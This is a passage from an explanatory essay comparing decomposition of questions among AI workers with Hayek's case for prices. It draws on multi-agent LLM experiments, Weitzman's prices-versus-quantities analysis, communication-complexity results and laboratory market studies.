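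The players started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in 288 ten-minute turns, or about 72 minutes per puzzle. That might have been enough to solve many of the puzzles if one person had worked on each without interruption. But the turns were unevenly spread, only 25 of the puzzles had more than five players, and most players had little practice. The organisers did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, and concluded only that it was probably less efficient.

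On one puzzle, a faulty line of code survived to the end of a chain of 41 players because nobody could understand the program well enough in ten minutes to find it. One player recalled a few cases where reading the problem and what earlier players had tried took the full ten minutes. A time limit restricts what a worker can take in, just as a text limit does, even when nothing in the notes is secret. Players made the most progress when the previous player had left a clear next step. On a puzzle about prime numbers, for instance, somebody could write a fast test for whether a number is prime without understanding the rest. The task was separable, like shelling one of Polanyi's peas, but an earlier player had to see that the test would be useful.

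Ought later tried a stricter kind of isolation. Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments, some valid and some invalid, for claims about film reviews. Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. These judgements exposed some of the invalid arguments, because an argument for a false claim tended to contain a step that looked implausible by itself. But participants disagreed a great deal about individual steps, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The researchers expected better results from larger trees, clearer guidelines and evidence other than direct quotations.

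This is mixed evidence for decomposition. A person can sometimes catch an error with almost no context, which is what a scheme for checking AI needs. But if two people disagree about the same step, the system needs a way to decide whom to believe, and neither person was given the context that might settle the disagreement.

### Asking more, telling more and asking what is missing

An asker can reduce these losses in several ways, most obviously by asking follow-up questions, as in iterated amplification. But in the web-search tests, a new request sometimes only reworded the old one and brought in little new information. Stojanovska and colleagues tried forbidding such repeats and telling workers to report failed searches. Both measures gave limited gains.

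The asker can pass along more context, though this gives up some of the protection that short messages offer. The added context can also be wrong, as it was when one asker described a book as a film. Copying the original request would have been safer than describing it.

The asker can also show the workers a draft conclusion and ask what it has missed. A technician who reads "the scanner can wait a year" will probably mention that the supplier is about to stop selling a part for it. This is the best of the replies because the asker doesn't have to guess what the worker knows. But the worker has to see the conclusion, which a strict limit on context would prevent.

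Psychologists commonly use hidden-profile tasks to study whether people volunteer what others don't know. Every member of a group gets some of the same facts, which favour a wrong answer, and some facts that nobody else has. The right answer becomes clear only when members combine their private facts. *Consilience* (2026) cites Lu, Yuan and McLeod's 2012 review of many such studies, which found that groups spent much more of their discussion on what everyone already knew than on what only one member knew. They also found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had all the facts.

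*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) turns this into HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks for testing language models. In one task, four agents choose where to go in an emergency. They all know that West City has hotels with supplies and lies across a bridge. Only one agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and only another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact looks decisive without the other. The agents aren't told that their information differs.

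Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups. Li and colleagues also tested people on three of the tasks. People's accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when it had all the facts. Discussion closed just over half the gap for people and about a third of it for GPT-4.1.

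Simple instructions helped GPT-4.1 only partly. Accuracy rose to 36.7% when Li and colleagues told the agents that others might have different information, and to 46.7% when they told the agents to share everything. Longer discussion didn't solve the problem either. Accuracy peaked at 15 rounds and fell at 20.

Two stronger measures worked much better on a sample of 18 tasks, where GPT-4.1's accuracy after ordinary discussion was 3.7%. In one, the researchers attached everything each agent knew to its first message, and accuracy rose to 92.6%. In the other, each agent had to share one or two relevant facts per round for two rounds and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summed up the evidence and voted. Accuracy rose to 80.0%, even though nobody told the agents that their information differed. Adding an agent that only summarised what the others had said brought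 GPT-4.1's accuracy to just 24.1%.

These are good results for an asker who is willing to ask what is wrong with a draft, but they come from small problems. The emergency task has eleven facts, and each agent knows eight of them, so two rounds of sharing can bring out much of what an agent knows. A worker with thousands of facts can't reveal them all and has to guess which ones matter.

There is also reason to be cautious about the low scores for ordinary discussion. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and Li and colleagues kept the ones it could solve with all the facts but not without them. The shared facts always point to the wrong answer, which won't always happen in real life. HiddenBench shows that groups of models can fail badly at pooling what they know, but it doesn't show how often they will.

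In HiddenBench, a group of equals works without a central asker, and its members still fail to share facts that only they hold. Central control therefore can't explain all the losses in a decomposition tree. People and models also leave out what they know because they don't realise that the others don't know it.

### When several agents do better than one

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared central control with other arrangements on a larger scale. They ran 260 configurations, combining nine models from three companies with six sets of tasks and five arrangements. In the independent arrangement, agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without checking them. In the centralised one, an orchestrator assigns work, reviews it and combines it, much as an asker does. In the decentralised one, all the agents debate with each other.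 The hybrid has an orchestrator and some conversation between workers.

| Arrangement | Financial analysis, against one agent | Planning, against one agent | Success rate over all tasks | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | – | – | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent | +57% | −70.0% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Centralised | +80.8% | −50.3% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Decentralised | +74.5% | −41.5% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
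| Hybrid | +73.1% | −39.1% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The percentages for finance and planning are relative changes. The 80.8% gain is a rise in success rate from 34.9% for one agent to 63.1% for a centralised team. Overall, teams did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read the regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, a third can study how its operations will change, and the orchestrator needs only their conclusions. In the planning tasks, which come from the game Minecraft, each step depends on the last. A single agent making a stone wall looks up the recipe, moves the stone to the crafting grid and makes the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and a third do the crafting, which was the only necessary work.

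This is Polanyi's distinction between peas and jigsaws, but the finance results contradict what he says about authority. Centralised teams, which had an orchestrator in charge, did far better than single agents and slightly better than decentralised teams. The orchestrator also seems to have kept some findings from being lost. Single agents failed to use something they had already established in between 15.8% and 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams and 11.2% for decentralised ones.

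The error amplification figures estimate, from records of what the agents did, how much extra work arises when agents fail to coordinate. They don't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, amplification by itself had no statistically significant effect on success.

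The study's most reliable finding is that adding agents tends to make results worse when a single agent already succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less to gain and the agents must still spend effort coordinating. The newest models in the study date from 2025. Stronger models will pass that threshold on more tasks, so the case for splitting work merely to get it done should weaken.

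This study provides little evidence about dispersed knowledge, however, because all the agents have the same tools and none starts with a fact the others can't look up.

### Giving every arrangement the same information

A team of five agents can do better than one because it is well organised, or simply because five agents read more than one does. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, credit Ao and colleagues with a proof that an experiment can't separate these explanations if it changes the organisation and the available information at once. They think most published comparisons have this flaw.

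Kim and colleagues tried to match single agents and centralised teams by giving them identical tools and prompts and an equal budget for reasoning, but the match seems incomplete. The two succeeded about equally often, so with equal budgets their successes per thousand tokens (short chunks of text) should have been about the same. The paper reports 67.7 for single agents and 21.5 for centralised teams. Presumably the equal budget doesn't count the messages agents send each other.

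Nechepurenko and Shuvalov ran a stricter test, using 100 yes-or-no questions about real events from Polymarket, a betting website. They had one model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the probabilities under five forms of organisation. The model and prompt template stayed the same, web search was off, and every question was settled after the model's training data ended. Three of the researchers' five advance predictions about the pattern of errors were correct. But no difference between any two forms of organisation remained statistically significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons. With 100 questions, the test could have detected only a large effect.

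If every agent is the same model with the same prompt and no search tool, no agent has a private fact to contribute, so the experiment can't test how well an arrangement finds dispersed knowledge. A fairer test of Hayek's argument would give different agents different facts and keep the full set of facts the same for each arrangement. HiddenBench does this for groups of equals, but it doesn't compare them with a central asker or a market.

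Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied the range between full central control and none. They used one model and the same five agents throughout, and varied a setting *d* from 0, where a central controller handles the whole request, to 1, where the agents pass it among themselves. In between, a coordinator splits the request and randomly assigns each part to be handled with or without the controller. Up to *d* = 0.5 the parts are small, and the agents handle each one without the controller with probability 2*d*. Above 0.5 the parts are larger, and the probability is 2*d* − 1. The agents therefore handle 60% of the small parts without the controller at *d* = 0.3, and 60% of the larger ones at *d* = 0.8.

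In five of six cases, some intermediate setting had a higher average accuracy than both extremes. This is weak evidence for a mixture, because chance would produce about the same result. Peng and colleagues tried fifteen settings, thirteen of them intermediate. If the setting made no difference, an intermediate one would still have the highest average 13 times out of 15, or in an expected 5.2 of the six cases. The comparison is also confounded because only the intermediate settings have a coordinator that splits the request beforehand. The finding that different settings suited different kinds of task is more plausible, and it agrees with Kim and colleagues.

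### Why discussion among peers is not a market

On web browsing, Kim and colleagues found that teams of equals did 9.2% better than single agents, while centralised teams did only 0.2% better. This isn't evidence for Hayek's case for markets, because the teams of equals worked by debating for several rounds until they reached a consensus. The agents didn't name a price for their work, buy the right to act or stake anything on being correct. They weren't rewarded for mentioning a crucial fact or penalised for confidently repeating an error.

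For the same reason, the failures in HiddenBench aren't evidence against markets. An agent that knows about the dam has no particular reason to mention it in a discussion, but might have one if it could profit from the others' ignorance. Even then, it might not see that the fact was worth money, because the dam matters mainly to someone who also knows how high the river is. These results also don't show how bidding would compare with a central program that assigns the work.

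No method of combining agents' opinions can yield more information than the agents would have if they pooled everything they privately know. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove this for voting and debate in *Multi-agent decision making*. They propose getting closer to that limit by estimating the probability each agent assigns to each answer and multiplying the estimates. This did better than voting and debate on six sets of test questions.

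Suppose two answers are initially equally likely, and two agents each give the first one 80%. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.64 for the first answer and 0.04 for the second, which makes the first about 94% likely. That is right if the agents have separate evidence. If both have read only the same page, the correct figure is still 80%, and multiplying counts that page twice.

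## Prices and quotas as messages between a centre and its workers

In most of those experiments, agents shared what they knew in ordinary text. But when the problem is how to divide something scarce, such as computing time, a worker can often convey what matters in a single number. In the 1960s, economists studied how a centre and its workers could find the best division by sending such numbers back and forth. The centre sets quotas in some of their methods and prices in others, though even with prices nobody has to own or sell anything. An asker managing a team of workers could use either.

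### Sharing eleven hours

Suppose a centre has *R* hours of computing time to divide among several workers. If worker *i* gets *x*ᵢ hours, the resulting work is worth *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) dollars. The centre wants to

maximise *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … subject to *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … = *R*.

The centre knows *R*, but only worker *i* knows *f*ᵢ. Say there are 11 hours and two workers, with

*f*₁(*x*) = 10*x* − *x*²/2 and *f*₂(*x*) = 20*x* − *x*².

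A worker's marginal value is the value per hour that a little more time would add. It is 10 − *x* for worker 1 and 20 − 2*x* for worker 2. If the two differ, the centre can raise the total by moving some time to the worker with the higher marginal value, so they are equal at the best split.

The centre can look for that split by sending quotas:

1. It gives each worker 5.5 hours. Worker 1 reports a marginal value of $4.50 an hour, and worker 2 reports $9.
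2. It moves an hour from worker 1 to worker 2, which leaves them with 4.5 and 6.5. They now report $5.50 and $7.
3. It moves another half hour. With 4 hours and 7 hours, both report $6, and the centre stops.

The total is now $32 + $91 = $123, compared with $119.625 under equal quotas. The $6 is the shadow price of computing time, because a little extra time would add value at that rate whichever worker received it.

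The centre can also look for the split by sending a price:

1. It announces $4 an hour. Each worker asks for time up to the point where more would be worth less than the price. Worker 1 asks for 6 hours and worker 2 for 8, which makes 14.
2. It raises the price to $5. They ask for 5 hours and 7.5, still too much.
3. At $6 they ask for 4 and 7, and the centre stops.

The price can be a number that each worker uses to decide how much to request, without any money changing hands. Lange's planning board was meant to find prices for a whole economy in this way.

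In *Two-Level Planning*, Kornai and Liptak (1965) worked out a quota method for national planning. The centre divides resources among the sectors of the economy, and each sector solves its own problem and reports shadow prices back. They treat this as a game between the centre and the sectors, and prove that, under certain conditions, the value of the game equals the best result a single planner with all the information could get. They have the two sides play the game repeatedly instead of solving it directly. This method is called fictitious play, and in each round each side responds to the average of what the other has done so far.

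George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe published a price method in 1960 for problems in which every value and limit is linear. The centre announces prices for the shared resources, and each division returns the plan that suits it best at those prices. The centre then finds the best mixture of all the plans it has received so far, works out new prices from that mixture, and asks again. When no new plan would help, the centre still has to issue quotas telling each division which mixture to carry out, because at the final prices a division may find several plans equally good.

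Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, gives little weight to the argument that prices save on communication because a centre with a thousand workers has to announce only one price but a thousand quotas. He calls it "a pretty thin reed", because nobody can say in advance how many rounds of adjustment either method will take. He sees no difference in principle between a centre that names prices and is told quantities and one that names quantities and is told marginal costs. He adds that private companies almost never run themselves on internal prices. Ford and General Motors tried some schemes of this kind and went back to ordinary planning. He admits that this is weak evidence against prices, because companies may exist to handle the cases in which prices work badly.

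### When only one worker knows that something has changed

Suppose worker 1 discovers a better use for computing time, so that its function becomes 13*x* − *x*²/2. Nobody else knows about it. The best split is now 5 hours and 6 hours, the shadow price is $8, and the total is $136.50.

If the centre runs another round, it will learn under either method that worker 1 now values extra hours more. With a quota of 4 hours, worker 1 reports a marginal value of $9 instead of $6. At a price of $6, it asks for 7 hours instead of 4. It doesn't have to explain what it discovered, just as the users of tin in Hayek's example don't have to know about the mine. Hayek's point about prices therefore also holds inside a hierarchy, and for reports of marginal value as well as prices.

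The two methods differ if work has to start before the centre can ask again. Under the old quotas, the workers still get 4 and 7 hours, and the total is only $1.50 below the maximum. Under the old price of $6, each worker asks for 7 hours, but only 11 of the 14 hours requested are available. The outcome then depends on how the centre handles the shortage.

| What happens after the change | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Total value |
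|---|---|---|---|
| Old quotas stay in force | 4 hours | 7 hours | $135.00 |
| Old price, worker 1 served first | 7 hours | 4 hours | $130.50 |
| Old price, both requests cut equally | 5.5 hours | 5.5 hours | $136.125 |
| New price of $8 | 5 hours | 6 hours | $136.50 |

The centre could also keep the old quotas and let the workers trade. Worker 1 would pay up to $9 an hour for a little more time, and worker 2 would give some up for anything over $6 an hour. After trading one hour, both value time at $8, so they stop. They have reached the best split without telling the centre anything. Weitzman says that when many firms produce the same thing, this arrangement is better in theory than quotas or prices alone. He credits it to J. H. Dales, who proposed a market in rights to pollute, with the government fixing the total.

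Trading works here because one hour of computing time is as good as another. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* extends Weitzman's analysis to tradable permits and concludes that they are never the most efficient choice when the regulated goods are complements, that is, when each is worth more if there is more of the other. Suppose two workers are each writing half of a program, and one sells its remaining time to the other. Both may gain, but the centre gets one excellent half and one that doesn't run.

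### Weitzman's formula

Weitzman wanted to know whether a price or a quota does less damage when the centre has to send one message and live with it for a while. He assumes that a worker produces an amount *q* of something, at a cost *C*(*q*) that the worker knows better than the centre does. The output has a benefit *B*(*q*) that depends on what the rest of the organisation needs, so the centre is the one in a position to judge it. The advantage of a price over a quota is then approximately

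Δ ≈ σ²*B*″/(2*C*″²) + σ²/(2*C*″).

Here σ² is the variance of the centre's error about marginal cost, and *C*″ is how steeply marginal cost rises as output grows. *B*″ is negative because each extra unit of output is worth less than the one before, and its size is how steeply marginal benefit falls.

Suppose marginal cost is α higher than the centre expected. A worker given a quota still produces the planned amount, while a worker given a price cuts output by α/*C*″. The cut avoids the most expensive units, which gains α²/(2*C*″). But marginal benefit rises as output falls, which reduces that gain by |*B*″|α²/(2*C*″²). Averaging the net gain over all possible errors gives the formula for Δ. The calculation treats both curves as quadratic near the planned output and assumes that uncertainty about costs is independent of uncertainty about benefits.

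A price is therefore better than a quota when *C*″ is larger than |*B*″|, and worse when it is smaller. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (2019), Torben Mideksa and Weitzman found that the same rule holds when several jurisdictions each regulate their own pollution while anticipating what the others will do, provided that their uncertainties are independent.

The formula also covers the sharing problem if a worker's value is treated as a negative cost. Worker 1's marginal value falls by $1 with each hour, so *C*″ is 1. Every hour that worker 1 takes comes from worker 2, whose marginal value changes by $2 an hour, so *B*″ is −2. Worker 1's discovery raised its marginal value by $3, so 3² replaces σ², and the formula gives 9 × (−2 + 1)/2, or −4.5. This equals the difference in the table between serving worker 1 first at the old price ($130.50) and keeping the old quotas ($135).

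If worker 2 makes the discovery instead, the price does better than the quota. Worker 2's function becomes 23*x* − *x*², while worker 1's is as it was at the start. Now *C*″ is 2 and *B*″ is −1, so Δ is 9 × (2 − 1)/8, or $1.125 in favour of the price. At the old price of $6, worker 2 takes 8.5 hours and leaves 2.5 for worker 1, for a total of $145.125, compared with $144 under the old quotas. The same discovery, worth $3 an hour in both cases, therefore favours a quota if worker 1 makes it and a price if worker 2 does.

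Weitzman thought that prices could go badly wrong more often than quotas could. If *C*″ is close to zero, a small error in the price causes a huge change in output. A $3 error moves output by 3 hours when *C*″ is 1, but by 30 hours when it is 0.1. His example of a steep benefit curve is a factory that needs a specialised kind of ball bearing. A shortage leaves machines and materials idle all along the line, while extra bearings sit in a warehouse. He would order a fixed number. In an emergency rescue he would also order a set number of flights, even if some of the planes had more valuable uses elsewhere, because a price might bring out too few.

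Prices do better when more independent workers make the same thing. With *n* workers whose costs are unrelated, the first term of the formula shrinks to 1/*n* of its size, because some workers produce more than the centre expected and others produce less, so the errors partly cancel. The price also moves work away from workers with high costs. But if all the workers' costs turn out higher than expected together, the errors don't cancel, and the formula is the same as for one worker.

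For an asker, this suggests giving orders for a subtask that everyone else is waiting for, such as the shared data format for a program ten workers are writing. A price is more promising when there are thousands of similar jobs, workers' costs differ, and it doesn't much matter if a few more or a few fewer get done today.

### How few numbers are enough

The centre can also use a price to prove that a plan is the best one. At $6 an hour, the most that worker 1 can gain after subtracting the price of its time is $32 − $24 = $8, and the most that worker 2 can gain is $91 − $42 = $49. The 11 hours are worth $66. However the centre divides them, the total can't exceed $8 + $49 + $66 = $123, which is what the split of 4 and 7 gives. Each worker only had to confirm that it wouldn't prefer a different number of hours at this price, and neither revealed its function.

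Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, describe how economists made Hayek's claim about information precise. Leonid Hurwicz, and Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, measured a procedure by the size of its message space, which is how many separate numbers its messages must contain. For economies with divisible goods and convex preferences (roughly, people prefer mixtures to extremes), they proved that verifying an efficient allocation takes at least as many numbers as announcing competitive prices and quantities. James Jordan later proved that the price mechanism is the only procedure that achieves this minimum while leaving nobody worse off than if they had not taken part.

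In the sharing problem, it is enough for the centre to announce two numbers, a price of $6 and a quota of 4 hours for worker 1. Worker 2's 7 hours follow from the total. Two numbers are enough however complicated the workers' value functions are, as long as each worker's marginal value keeps falling.

The proof needs a continuity condition because otherwise somebody could pack two numbers into one by interleaving their digits, and then claim to have sent only one. A tiny error in the combined number can completely change its meaning.

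The theorem is also about checking an allocation that somebody has already proposed. Segal (2006) calls this the problem of verifying efficiency. Nisan and Segal imagine an oracle who knows everyone's preferences and has to convince an outsider who doesn't. Finding the right price may take many more messages than checking it, and the theorem excludes the effort each worker spends working out what it wants.

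Nisan and Segal dropped the assumption that goods are divisible. They proved that any procedure that finds the allocation with the highest total value must also reveal prices that support it, meaning prices at which every participant would choose their part of that allocation. The result does not depend on incentives, since it holds even if everyone answers truthfully. It therefore applies even when an asker only interviews the workers and never mentions a price.

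Suppose such an asker has to give one item to worker A or worker B. After some questions, the asker knows that A values it at $7 or more and B at $5 or less, so A should have it. Any price between $5 and $7 would have the same result, because A would buy at that price and B would not. But if the answers don't rule out A valuing the item at $6 and B at $8, no such price exists, and the asker hasn't yet shown who should get the item.

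The general proof extends this reasoning to any number of alternatives. For each alternative allocation, each worker has a largest possible gain from switching to it, given the messages so far. Each worker answers from private knowledge, so the largest gains for all workers could occur together. If the chosen allocation is best, these gains can't add up to more than zero across workers. Setting each worker's price of switching equal to that worker's largest possible gain leaves nobody wanting to switch, so these are supporting prices.

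The theorem only partly supports Hayek. Its prices may differ from person to person and may apply only to whole bundles of goods, whereas in Hayek's example everyone sees a single price for tin.

Suppose two specialists are free for a day. Project X needs both and is worth $10,000 with them, but nothing with only one. Project Y can use either one and is then worth $6,000. The best choice is to give both to project X. Each specialist must cost at least $6,000 to keep project Y from hiring one, but then the pair costs at least $12,000, which is more than project X is worth. No price per specialist works, so the pair needs a separate price, such as $8,000 for both and $7,000 for either one alone.

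With *L* items there are 2ᴸ − 1 possible bundles, and Nisan and Segal prove that, in the worst case, a procedure for dividing the items between two people has to reveal a price for every bundle. To see why clever questions don't help, suppose specialist A is worth $1 to one project, specialist B is worth $2 and both together are worth $10, while to another project A is worth $8, B is worth $9 and both are worth $10. Every way of dividing the specialists between the projects is then worth exactly $10 in total. A procedure has to determine every one of these figures to guarantee that no other division is even slightly better than the one it has chosen.

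For 30 items, this means more than a billion numbers, which Nisan and Segal call "beyond the capabilities of any human or machine". A computer can now easily send that many. Working out what each bundle is worth is harder, and every extra item doubles the number of bundles, so 60 items make more than a billion billion.

Approximation doesn't get rid of the problem, although such exact ties between two projects' values are unlikely and an asker would usually settle for a good allocation instead of the best. With two workers, the centre can always secure at least half of the best possible total by giving everything to whichever values the whole lot more. Nisan and Segal prove that guaranteeing any larger share takes a number of bits that grows exponentially with the number of items. Their lower bound is about 155 million bits for 30 items and about 10¹⁷ for 60. They prove a similar result for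 average performance under some patterns of preferences, though they don't claim those patterns are realistic.

Far less communication is needed if the items are substitutes, meaning that when one becomes more expensive, people don't want any less of the others. One price per item is then enough, and Nisan and Segal describe a practical way to approximate the best allocation closely. If the items meet only the weaker condition that each is worth less the more a worker already has, exact efficiency can still require communication that grows exponentially with the number of items. But the centre can get at least half the best possible total value by going through the items in order and giving each to whichever worker reports the largest gain from it. For 30 items and two workers, the workers report only 60 numbers.

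### Subquestions as goods

A price works well for allocating computing time because workers can use any amount of it, but subquestions are usually indivisible. Suppose the centre has 11 hours to allocate between two investigations, each worth $30 if it gets 6 hours and nothing if it gets less. At any price below $5 an hour, both workers ask for 6 hours, for a total of 12, one more than the centre has. At any price above $5, neither asks for any. The centre can easily solve this by ordering one investigation and turning the other down.

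Subquestions also complement one another. In the hospital, knowing that a supplier will stop selling a part matters only if the part is likely to fail, and the failure rate matters less if anyone can buy a replacement. An asker might pay little for either answer alone but a great deal for both. Pricing subquestions separately can then fail in the same way as pricing the two specialists separately. The difficulty is smaller when subquestions are substitutes, meaning different ways of finding out the same thing, such as asking the supplier or another hospital.

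Answers also differ from ordinary goods in that any number of people can use the same one, whereas a tonne of tin used by one person is unavailable to everyone else. Suppose an answer costs $10 to produce and three askers value it at $5, $4 and $3. It is worth producing because they value it at $12 in total, but no single price would cover its cost. The worker would receive $9 from three buyers at $3, $8 from two at $4, or $5 from one at $5. Charging the askers $4, $3.50 and $2.50 would cover the cost and leave each of them better off. Economists call such personal prices for a shared good Lindahl prices, and Nisan and Segal stated their theorem in those terms in an earlier draft, *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Lindahl Prices* (2003).

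Setting Lindahl prices requires knowing what the answer is worth to each asker, and each asker has a reason to understate it. A centre that pays for the answer out of a common budget and gives it to everyone avoids haggling over prices, though it still has to judge whether the answer is worth $10. This argument for central provision applies to a large share of what workers in a decomposition tree produce.

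All these methods also start with a list of things to allocate. Worker 1's discovery reached the centre because it changed how much worker 1 wanted of something the centre was already offering. The technician who knows about the part can't pass on her knowledge this way if the hospital prices only its three original subquestions. A price on her time would help a little, because she could request an hour to look into spare parts, and the request would show that she thought the hour was worth the price. But she would still need to know that somebody was deciding about the scanner, and she would need a way to report what she found.

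### Markets in the laboratory

The theorems don't show whether real people can find the right prices when each knows only their own situation. Vernon Smith, an economist who pioneered laboratory markets, addressed this question in *Markets as Economizers of Information* (1982). The experimenter privately gives each buyer a value for the good and each seller a cost, and pays them according to their gains. The experimenter can therefore calculate the best possible set of trades, although no participant can. In a double auction, buyers call out bids and sellers call out offers, and anyone may accept at any time.

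Smith's "Hayek hypothesis" was that such a market would capture most of the possible gains from trade even though everyone's values and costs were private. He surveyed data from laboratory markets and found strong support for it. Al-Ubaydli and Boettke (2010), whose field study borrows his title, call the hypothesis the most important of several testable predictions in Hayek's work.

*Testing the Hayek hypothesis* (Al-Ubaydli, Boettke and Albrecht, 2022) reviews later tests outside the laboratory. In the main ones, the economist John List recruited people at a sports memorabilia convention. Twelve dealers acted as sellers and twelve visitors as buyers. They walked around and bargained as they normally would, each knowing only their own value or cost. In one version, the total gains were largest if seven particular buyers traded with seven particular sellers. Across 90 market periods, the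 traders achieved 90% of the possible gains on average, and 95% from the third period of each session onwards.

Children under 13 reached only 69% overall, but 89% if they had traded before. More experience didn't always help. In a further test with adults, the figure was 93% when only the buyers were experienced and 82% when both sides were, though List ran just one session of each kind. *Testing the Boundaries of the Double Auction* reports that prices moved away from their competitive level when some traders had market power, but that giving everyone full information about values and costs didn't have this effect.

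These results are impressive for people who knew so little about one another, but no planner took part. If a centre had asked the 24 traders for their numbers and they had answered honestly, it could have found the best trades with a short calculation. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues note that Hayek wanted to compare markets with exchange run by a government, and suggest testing this with a committee that sets the price.

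Smith's test also covers only part of Hayek's claim. Irwin and Yuengert (2016), in *The Laboratory as a Discovery Process?*, point out that Hayek wrote about facts no single mind can know, whereas the experimenter in a laboratory market knows them all, even though no trader does. They add that Hayek didn't judge markets by their efficiency, partly because people's preferences change over time.

Gode and Sunder (1993) asked how much of this success comes from the traders. They replaced people with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers, with no memory, strategy or learning. They then barred each program from buying for more than its value or selling for less than its cost. With this rule, the programs captured close to 100% of the possible gains.

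Programs that bid at random reach high efficiency partly because the most valuable trades are the easiest to make by accident. A buyer who values the good at $10 and a seller whose cost is $2 can trade at any price in between, while a buyer who values it at $6 can never trade with a seller whose cost is $7. The high efficiency also depends on a rule in Gode and Sunder's version of the auction, where each trade cancelled all the other bids and offers, so the programs kept drawing new random prices.

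This is encouraging for a market among AI workers, because it means the workers don't have to be shrewd traders. But each of Gode and Sunder's programs started with the exact value or cost of the good it traded. A worker bidding on a subtask has to estimate its own cost, and the language models that Fradkin and Krishnan tested were bad at this.

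## Whether the argument applies to copies of one mind with one goal

The buyers and sellers at the sports memorabilia convention each had a number that nobody else knew, and each wanted to keep as much of the gain as possible. Workers in HCH, the ideal tree in which a person consults copies of themselves, start out knowing the same things and all want to help the person at the top. Someone who favours decomposition can therefore object that Hayek's argument doesn't apply, either because copies have no dispersed knowledge or because workers who share a goal have no use for prices.

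### What a copy brings and what it learns

A copy starts with the person's memories, skills and habits of judgement, then learns things that depend on its place in the tree, from the documents it reads, the tools it uses and the answers to its own subquestions. Suppose the hospital administrator puts the scanner question to two copies of herself. One learns from the maintenance log that the cooling pump has failed twice in three years, and the other learns from the supplier's letters that the supplier will soon stop selling that pump. The copies started out identical, but each now has only half of the reason to replace the scanner, and neither half looks urgent by itself.

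In the web-search tests by Stojanovska and colleagues, language models lost facts in this way even though the workers were copies of the asker's model.

But such losses are easier to repair among copies than among different people. If the administrator doubts a report on the letters, she can have another copy read them, and a copy can redo any calculation. She can't send a second person who has the technician's years of experience in the basement. So the tree can use more labour to recover much of what a copy learns. The exceptions are observations nobody can repeat, such as a remark the supplier made on the telephone or a test that used up the only sample. And repeating the work helps only if the asker suspects there is something to find.

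Copies also have less trouble with tacit knowledge, because the one giving an instruction has the same skills as the one receiving it. "Tell me about anything that would worry me" is a fairly precise instruction to a copy, though it would be vague to a stranger. But the copy reading the letters won't worry about the pump unless she knows that somebody is thinking of keeping the scanner.

The objection is therefore right about what copies bring, but using copies also limits decomposition, because the tree then has only one person's expertise. No copy of the administrator would notice that the scanner sounds wrong, and a market among such copies wouldn't reveal it either. If the workers are different people or different models, they know more between them, but there is also more that the asker could miss.

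### Prices among people who trust one another

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, and Wei Dai, best known for proposing an early form of digital money, argued about shared goals in 2022. Wentworth had called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and expected it to have the usual troubles of bureaucracies. Dai pointed to two differences between HCH and a human organisation. People in an organisation have different interests, even if most of them are consciously trying to help. They are also expensive, so an organisation has to limit how many it employs, while an ideal tree can have any number of coordinators.

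Dai based the point about interests on economic theory. The models that explain why large firms exist, or why monopolies do harm, assume that the participants want different things. A monopolist, for example, charges more than a product costs to make, so some people who would pay that cost go without. If the seller cared about the buyers' interests as much as its own, it would serve them too. Dai argued that if the participants had the same interests, all or most of the inefficiency in the models would disappear.

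Wentworth had read some of the same literature and thought the main difficulty was credit assignment, or working out how much each contributor added to a joint result. Economists usually study this as a problem of rewarding people, but a group with one goal also needs the information to decide which work to expand and which to drop. Wentworth said the same of prices, which show where a resource is worth most and so are useful even to a group in which nobody is selfish. The example of the two workers who shared eleven hours of computing time, for instance, works just as well if both care only about the total.

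Another participant supported Wentworth with the example of a shared house early in the covid pandemic. The residents spent hours every week negotiating rules, such as whether they could order takeaway if they put it in the oven for 20 minutes. They then agreed that anyone could do what they wanted if they paid the house $1 per microcovid, a one-in-a-million chance of catching covid. An evening with a 1-in-10,000 chance of infection would cost $100. The residents trusted each other to report honestly, and the charge still saved them a lot of negotiation.

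Dai didn't dispute this but added that people with rival interests also have a reason to misstate their prices, which prevents some trades that would benefit both sides. Dai thought the effort of working out what somebody else loses from an action might not matter much in a tree with unlimited free labour.

The house is good evidence that prices can be useful among honest people. It's weaker evidence about people with a single goal, because the resident who went out enjoyed the evening while everyone at home shared the risk. The residents also set the $1 price without a market, by estimating what an infection would cost each of them and adding up the figures, much as a planner would. An outsider who used other assumptions and left out long-lasting illness put the cost of an infection at $84,600 instead of $1 million, which would have made the charge about 8 cents. Another household used a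 quota, capping the risk each person could impose. The example supports replacing long negotiations with a number, but it doesn't support having people bid against each other.

Free labour also helps the tree less than Dai suggests. In Ought's thought experiment, an asker who spent all 15 minutes reading 100 answers would have nine seconds for each. More workers could condense the answers, at the risk of losing facts. Free labour would also make markets cheaper, because the time workers spend preparing bids would be free.

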